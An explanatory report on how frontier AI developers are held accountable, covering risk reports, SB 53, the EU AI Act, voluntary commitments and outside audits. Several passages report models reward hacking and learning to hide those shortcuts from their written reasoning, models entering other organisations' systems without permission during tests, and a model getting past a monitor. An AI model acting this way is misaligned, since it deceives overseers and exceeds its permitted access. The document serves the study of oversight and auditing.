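Some developers also publish risk reports arguing how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues partly from claims that the company's models were weak at deception in complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic also considered whether deception by the models could have skewed these findings, and admitted that it lacked high confidence that its tests had brought out the models' full abilities. Readers can look for gaps in this reasoning, but they have to trust the underlying results unless an outside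 reviewer, such as the evaluation group METR, is given more access.

### What California and the EU require

California has made some of this reporting compulsory. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, puts the heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

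Other reports go only to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full law, requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, although the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027. The law defines an incident narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it leads to death or injury.

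The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a lie has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, so the fine alone deters only lies worth less than that to the company. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of that. Several violations or a loss of trust could cost the company more. The law also protects employees who report wrongdoing, which should make exposure more likely.

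Each developer writes its own framework, so the law punishes a company for skipping a demanding test only if the company promised to run it. That gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it withholds details to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

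California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check any of this. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but lawmakers left that requirement out of the final act, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 would cease to apply if Congress overrode state AI laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

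The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which it sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. These reports go mainly to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

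### Clubs without swords

Before these laws, developers had made voluntary commitments to governments. These commitments work much like the clubs that companies in other industries join. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights of unreleased models and reporting publicly on what their models could do. In return, they could present themselves as responsible developers with the government's approval.

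The standard was loose. For example, companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a promise that almost no company could be shown to have broken. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could match the best existing model without having to follow it. The version for the September signatories covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

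There was almost no way to enforce the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and no procedure for expelling a company that did. The administration that had collected the promises left office in January 2025 and no longer had any power over the companies. Its successor didn't cancel the promises, so the companies could go on citing them.

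At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. This promise was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris summit in February 2025. But publication doesn't show whether a company follows its framework, and the Seoul commitments included no provision for anyone to check.

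Members can also leave when they like. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped this pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Google had made the pledge independently of either club, but Wildeford thinks companies can abandon voluntary commitments with few immediate consequences.

Wildeford still sees some value in them. Governments can learn which rules are workable before making them law, as they did in aviation. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent also look at what similar companies do, so a widely kept promise can become the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed it. This would give the clubs an outside sanction, but only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

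In September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This adds the audits that the earlier clubs lacked, but the auditors report to the board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and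 police yourselves".

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitments, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

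The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies about 40 per cent. The members may have kept their promises better, but they are also mostly large developers with more staff to write about what they do.

The averages for particular promises need careful reading:

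| Promise | Average score | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A reward scheme needs publicity, so silence is hard to excuse |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Describing security could help thieves |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Companies may not be free to disclose what they shared |

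(The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for the protection of weights, but 17 per cent is the figure that fits the individual companies' scores.)

A zero can therefore mean that a company kept its promise but didn't publish the evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 companies keep a promise, half of those publish evidence, and those that break it publish nothing. Seventy companies then score zero, and 30 of them, or 43 per cent, have kept the promise. A zero is some evidence of a breach, but far from proof. The need for secrecy only partly excuses a zero, because at least one company published evidence for each indicator on weight security.

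A score of 1 can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation. Companies also seem more willing to publish information that helps them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, but even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its models' limitations.

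### Admissions that nobody forced

The best argument for first-party reports is that insiders can see things outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google involving a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

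*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report on a model that learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts but kept taking them. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

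Google probably could have kept this quiet, because the training run was small and not part of any product. That makes the admission more creditable, but it also means Google risked little by making it. The admission also supported Google's advice that other developers shouldn't train on their models' reasoning either. It is therefore good evidence about the danger of such training, but weaker evidence that Google would disclose a serious fault in a model it sells.

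Anthropic made a more damaging admission about the same kind of mistake. A technical error had exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the grading system in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and had also affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, thanked the company for its openness but criticised it at length because a separate error of this type had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood added that the error did limited damage to the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report, which didn't rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

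Outsiders had little chance of discovering that error for themselves. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. These reports are a weaker sign of candour, because the owners of those systems might have found the intrusions and announced them first.

### Internal audit

Anthropic's error also shows that a company can have full access to its own systems and still fail to check where the fault is. Redwood thought checking 100 random samples of what the grading system received would probably have caught the fault. If 8 per cent of samples were faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 is about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

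*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies create a permanent team to check how they manage risk. It draws on the "three lines" model of corporate governance. The staff who build and run the AI models manage the resulting risks, and specialists in risk or compliance advise and monitor them. Internal auditors then examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board. An internal auditor wouldn't usually test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but would check whether the safety team had run that test properly and whether executives had acted on the result.

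*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers who should carry out internal audits and how often. A company can employ its own auditors, which makes secrets easier to protect, or hire contractors, who may be more independent of its managers. Frequent audits keep up with fast-changing models but interrupt more work. The paper also suggests that internal audit could help companies meet their duty under the EU code to assess systemic risk.

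Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, that audits slow the company down, and that they work only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. Even then, the public benefits only if the company fixes the problem or publishes the finding.

### Late reports and movable rules

Companies have sometimes released models without the reports that should accompany them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until April, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said none was needed because it wasn't a frontier model.

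These replies are reasonable up to a point, since a weaker model or a limited trial usually needs less scrutiny. But people outside Google were already using the "experimental" model, and GPT-4.1 did badly in Anthropic's tests that summer, so its safety would have been worth reporting. California's law now requires a report by the time of release. It exempts models that a company shares mainly for others to help develop or evaluate, so a company could still argue about what counts as an experiment.

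Reports that arrive on time can still be flattering. Zvi found that Google compared Argon with whichever of two older models made it look better, most clearly in the tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Many of the scores had too little explanation for readers to interpret them, and Google kept the details of its safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. Google said it had expanded its reporting because models were improving quickly and managing their risks required "greater transparency and accountability". The 217 pages show that it did expand its reporting, but readers still can't tell whether a given omission protects a trade secret or hides a weak result.

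Developers can also rewrite their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause addresses the problem that a company that keeps its safeguards can fall behind one that drops them, which Wildeford compares to a prisoner's dilemma. But if every developer had such a clause, a single company releasing a high-risk system without these safeguards could allow all the others to relax their requirements.

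Developers also choose what to make promises about. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's published roadmap of high-priority safety goals contained no goal for alignment, the work of making sure a model's aims are the ones its developers intended.

Zvi also observes that developers increasingly make "holistic" assessments, running many tests and then forming an overall judgement. This can be sensible, because a dangerous model may pass a badly designed test, and Zvi thinks the three leading labs' decisions have seemed reasonable so far. But the approach works only if the people in charge take safety seriously, and it makes compliance harder to audit. If a framework sets a maximum test score, an auditor can check the result against it. If the framework requires only an overall judgement, a company can release a worrying model without breaking any rule an auditor could point to.

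## What can an outside auditor see at a frontier AI developer?

An outside auditor can usually report problems more freely than a developer's own staff can, but it has to find them first. Like anyone else, it can query a model that is on sale. But most of the evidence about whether the company kept its safety promises is in test logs, approval emails and the memories of its staff, and the company controls access to all of these.

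### What developers keep secret, and why

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. Developers also guard their training data and methods, which competitors could imitate. Some safety findings are dangerous to disclose. A transcript from a test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons may name pathogens, and the exact settings of a filter would help people get past it. Logs can contain users' personal data, and export controls may forbid showing some information to foreign nationals.

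Developers also have the same legal worry as when rivals test each other's models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a review could help prove negligence.

In 2025, the leading developers described their approach to outside assessment through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum said that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", that developers should protect weights and training data, and that assessors should show they can keep secrets before receiving any. It added that few organisations can do these assessments well and that the tests have no agreed technical standards.

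The worry about leaks is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They report that in one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. An auditor that works for several AI developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

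If the developer decides what counts as "minimum necessary", it can leave out whatever would embarrass it, and the auditor can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is the unravelling argument again, and it works only if the auditor knows that something is missing.

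### From the public product to the company's files

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries. At the time, publicly known outside audits of leading models had involved little more than sending prompts and reading the answers, which is called black-box access. This kind of testing can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible prompt. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

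White-box access lets an auditor examine and alter the calculations inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but may miss the topics on which the answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether the model's internal state encodes the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes restores dangerous abilities that safety training had only hidden. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

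*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. By querying a system, auditors can observe its behavior instead of relying on a document's description. Queries also work on any kind of model and create fewer security risks than deeper access. Google made a stronger claim to the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

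Even with complete access to a model, an auditor learns little about what the company's staff did. Finding that out requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes documents, code, training data and internal test results.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Queries to the released model, with its safeguards on | Whether the product fails in the ways tested |
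| Black-box, before release | Queries to unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off or the model's reasoning visible | Whether dangerous abilities show up under ordinary testing |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and limited retraining | How capable the model is, more precisely, including some hidden abilities |
| White-box | All of the model's internals | What the model can do, with the most confidence |
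| Records and staff | Test logs, training records, approvals, interviews | Whether the company did what it promised |

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, though evaluators might get only yes-or-no assurances about the company's own tests. Grey-box access with fuller information would suit a model much more capable than the last. White-box access with comprehensive information would be reserved for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluators' findings. Each step up carries more risk for the developer. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider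 work out its size and design.

Evaluators also need time. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues say outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators can often find only the obvious problems in one to three weeks.

A tester who must wait for public release may also miss the period when a developer is already using its strongest model internally. Developers use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. But in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report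 (February to March 2026)* describes.

### Reviews of whether a company follows its own rules

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not assess whether the framework is strict enough. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

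The proposal sorts the evidence into four tiers and rates how confidential each item is:

| Tier | Examples | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts; board minutes | Low; medium |
| Procedural | Internal reports; approval emails | Low; medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews; watching a process from start to finish | Medium; high |
| Technical | Test results; system logs; model design | High |

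These ratings suggest that an auditor could check many promises without seeing the secrets that developers most fear losing. For example, an auditor could find out whether a company approved a release before its tests were finished by comparing the dates on a report and an email, without access to the model weights. The ratings are only the researchers' judgement, and a report on a biological weapons test is more sensitive than one on staff training. Still, the ratings make it harder to argue that confidentiality rules out compliance audits altogether.

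The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from practice. Interviews can fill some of the gap, since employees occasionally tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a successful release. Staff who know that reviewers will read their messages may move awkward conversations elsewhere.

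A reviewer also has to turn the framework into questions with definite answers. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues would break this promise into checks such as whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews the threats every quarter. Without such checks, the reviewer may mark the company as compliant with commitments so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

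No existing type of firm is well suited to the whole job. Homewood and colleagues rate the big four accounting firms highly on compliance work and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation groups such as METR know the technology well but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Pairing the two is the obvious answer, but it may leave unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

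In the least thorough review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm would read documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer would announce only that a review had taken place. The most thorough would use all four tiers of evidence, and the developer would publish a summary and give a fuller report to governments and large customers in confidence. Both count as third-party audits, but the public would learn almost nothing from the first, because the reviewer would see little and the developer wouldn't publish the findings. A reader who knows only that an "independent review" took place can't tell which kind it was. Casper and colleagues therefore think that auditors should disclose what access they had.

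### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale that would give readers this information. They start from the premise that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor might find that a developer's main chatbot is well protected, while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter a week after the audit, or protect its public service carefully but leave the computers that store the model weights exposed.

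Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
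| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | That the parts it samples are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, all relevant records and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
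| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That result is only weak evidence of compliance, because the auditor can't tell whether the company's practice matches its documents. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

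The two higher levels are out of reach mainly because the auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safeguard or carry the weights out on a USB stick, and neither leaves much of a trace. To rule out a secret model, the auditor has to account for the company's computing power. Suppose a company's chips ran for 100 million hours last year and the auditor can explain 98 million of those hours. The other 2 million could be faults and idle time, or an undisclosed training run.

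Findings also go out of date quickly, since a company can change a model's settings in minutes, so the higher levels need continuous monitoring. The evidence that would reassure a sceptic is often information the company wants to keep secret. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty, and governments have had to develop special technology to get around it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest simpler remedies, such as rewarding whistleblowers and having auditors work permanently inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants and large banks.

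### How much access reverses the ranking

An outside audit can be less informative than a company's self-report if the auditor has too little access. In the earlier example, a firm's own staff saw 90 per cent of breaches but reported only 20 per cent of those, so a clean self-report raised the estimated chance of compliance only from 0.70 to 0.74.

Suppose that an outsider can only query the product, that a quarter of all breaches affect how the model behaves, and that the outsider would notice 60 per cent of those and none of the rest. Its chance of seeing a breach, *a*, is then 0.15. Even if it reports 90 per cent of what it sees, *ar* is only 0.135, and a clean report raises the chance of compliance to 0.73. Out of 300 firms in breach, the outsider exposes about 40, compared with 54 for the self-audits.

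The outside audit is the more credible of the two when

*a* (outsider) × *r* (outsider) > *a* (company) × *r* (company).

With these numbers, the order changes once the outsider sees more than 20 per cent of breaches, since 0.20 × 0.9 is 0.18. The outsider already sees 15 per cent, so to reach 20 per cent it needs to spot only one in fifteen of the breaches that don't affect the model's behaviour. A few dated test records and some interviews might be enough.

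The threshold depends on how candid the company is. If a law or the fear of leaks led its staff to report 40 per cent of the breaches they saw, the outsider would have to see more than 40 per cent of breaches to do better. The comparison also depends on the kind of promise. If outsiders start with a confidence of 0.70 in every promise, a clean report from the query-only tester raises it to 0.84 for promises about the model's behaviour but leaves it at 0.70 for promises about what happens inside the company. The self-report raises it to 0.74 for both.

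A developer can also cancel the value of access by attaching conditions to it. If it lets an auditor see 60 per cent of breaches but insists on approving the report, the auditor's chance of reporting a breach it sees might drop to 30 per cent. The product *ar* would then be 0.18, and the audit would be worth no more than the company's own account.

But an auditor can be more credible than a self-report without giving outsiders much confidence. For a clean report to make outsiders 95 per cent sure that no breach occurred, an auditor that reports 90 per cent of what it sees would have to see about 97 per cent of breaches. An auditor that works from samples and trusts the company not to deceive it is unlikely to be able to promise that. All these inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a little access to records is enough to restore the usual ranking, and that far more access is needed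 to make outsiders confident in a clean report.

### Looking without taking anything away

Other industries have long let outsiders read secrets without keeping copies. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where a few cleared people study documents that the rest of their firm never sees. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI developer could escort auditors while they work on its premises, record which files they open and split the most sensitive material between them. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic has already given it an unredacted copy of a risk report. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors would be a greater danger than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

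A developer can build an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could practise on a mock model and then submit their code to run on the real one. The interface is hard to design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Secure enclaves let an auditor test a model without showing the test questions to the developer, which may otherwise train its next model on them, even by accident. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The developer and the auditor check the fingerprint to confirm what the software will do. The developer then sends in its model, the auditor sends in its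 questions, and neither sees what the other sent.

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first such test of a developer's proprietary model against another organisation's private questions. With MLCommons, which owns the questions, and AVERI, an auditing research institute, they ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on harmful requests that no model had seen. They ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, a small and very old model, and five rows of data.

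The auditors still had to trust Google on several points. They couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google also supplied the cloud computer and the service that verified the chip's signature. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and the next step is to use many linked together, as the largest models require. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code reviews now slow the work more than the hardware does.

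An enclave alone also doesn't show that the model inside it is the one customers use. Commercial services may help with this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes a policy, which outsiders can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

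Cryptography could remove the need to trust the company's hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. It first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to a specific model without revealing the model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can establish that a particular model produced a given answer, that the company carried out each step of training on the data it declared, or that the training had some property, such as protecting privacy.

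These proofs are still too slow for most frontier audits. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving a large model's whole training process takes too much computation to be practical. Instead, they prove how well the finished model scores on text that the auditor helps choose. For a short piece of text and a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations they covered, and checking it took less than half a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need nearly three hours for the same text.

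Spot checks require fewer resources. *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes that a company that fine-tunes a model for a client should seal its records as it works, so that an auditor can later rerun a selection of the steps. If 5 per cent of the steps were false, rerunning 60 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one step in 10,000 were false, the chance would be 0.6 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating but likely to miss a single false step, even a decisive one.

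A proof or a sealed record also covers only what the company put into it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) distinguish how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have altered it. An auditor with complete access to logs that the company can edit may have weaker evidence than it thinks. Even an unaltered record can be incomplete. The paper cites a verification service that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public web addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. Each reading had a valid fingerprint, even though it may have covered only part of the page.

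### Auditors that use the developer's own models

AI can also help auditors review more evidence than people could read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could summarise material too sensitive to show auditors directly. Using the developer's own model is convenient because the documents can stay inside the company. But a model from the same family as the one under audit may share its blind spots.

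Suppose that two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of faults, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If the developer's checks and the auditor's each miss 10 per cent of faults and err independently, both miss only 1 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent. An outside audit matters most for the faults that the developer's own checks have missed. An independent auditor would catch 90 per cent of those, but a correlated one would catch only 45 per cent. Using the developer's model can therefore halve *a* for these faults, even if the auditor has full access and fully intends to report what it finds.

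Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, checkers from the same family fail together because they share components. A third checker from that family would lower the share of missed faults only from 5.5 to 5.3 per cent, and adding more would never lower it much further. A third checker that also missed 10 per cent of faults, but independently of the other two, would lower the share to 0.55 per cent.

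Switching to another company's model may not achieve that independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Decades ago, software engineers found that 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. An auditor can reduce the risk by having people recheck the most important evidence, but those people may also struggle with the cases the models found hard.

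## What have outside reviews of frontier AI developers established?

Much of what the public knows about frontier AI developers from outside sources comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR usually assesses how dangerous a company's models are, rather than whether the company followed its own rules. Its reviews still show how much outside reviewers get to see in practice, who controls what they publish, and whether they ever contradict the company.

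### Agreeing for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2. One section concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be good at acting in secret, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It thought its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain situations, and it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

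METR reached the same conclusion in October, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

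If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they get stronger unless something else improves. Someone who heard only that an outside reviewer had agreed with Anthropic would have missed this warning.

METR took no payment for the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could find weaknesses in its arguments but couldn't check the test results behind them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

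### What the missing examples showed

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

As with Google's report on Argon, readers usually can't tell whether a gap protects a secret or hides a weakness. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell them whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the report's claims, without revealing that evidence. In this case, readers of the public report had reason to think less of Anthropic's monitoring.

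Anthropic may have removed the examples for safety rather than to look better. An account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone do it again, so a company may have the best reason to withhold the examples that embarrass it most. Redaction can therefore make a report on safeguards look better even if the company acts in good faith. But companies also withhold details of safeguards that work, so redaction won't always make them look better.

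A veto is more worrying than a redaction because it can hide the fact that a review existed. If a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoes three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, one of them critical. The share of critical reviews then appears to be 14 per cent instead of 40. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a critical review to be published, but outsiders could notice a vetoed review only if they knew it was being written.

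METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts for its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier Claude models was very low. But in May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could see what had changed. Because METR sometimes disagrees with Anthropic, outsiders can learn more from the reviews in which it agrees.

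### More access and more redactions

METR had much closer access to Anthropic's work between August and October 2026, when it spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

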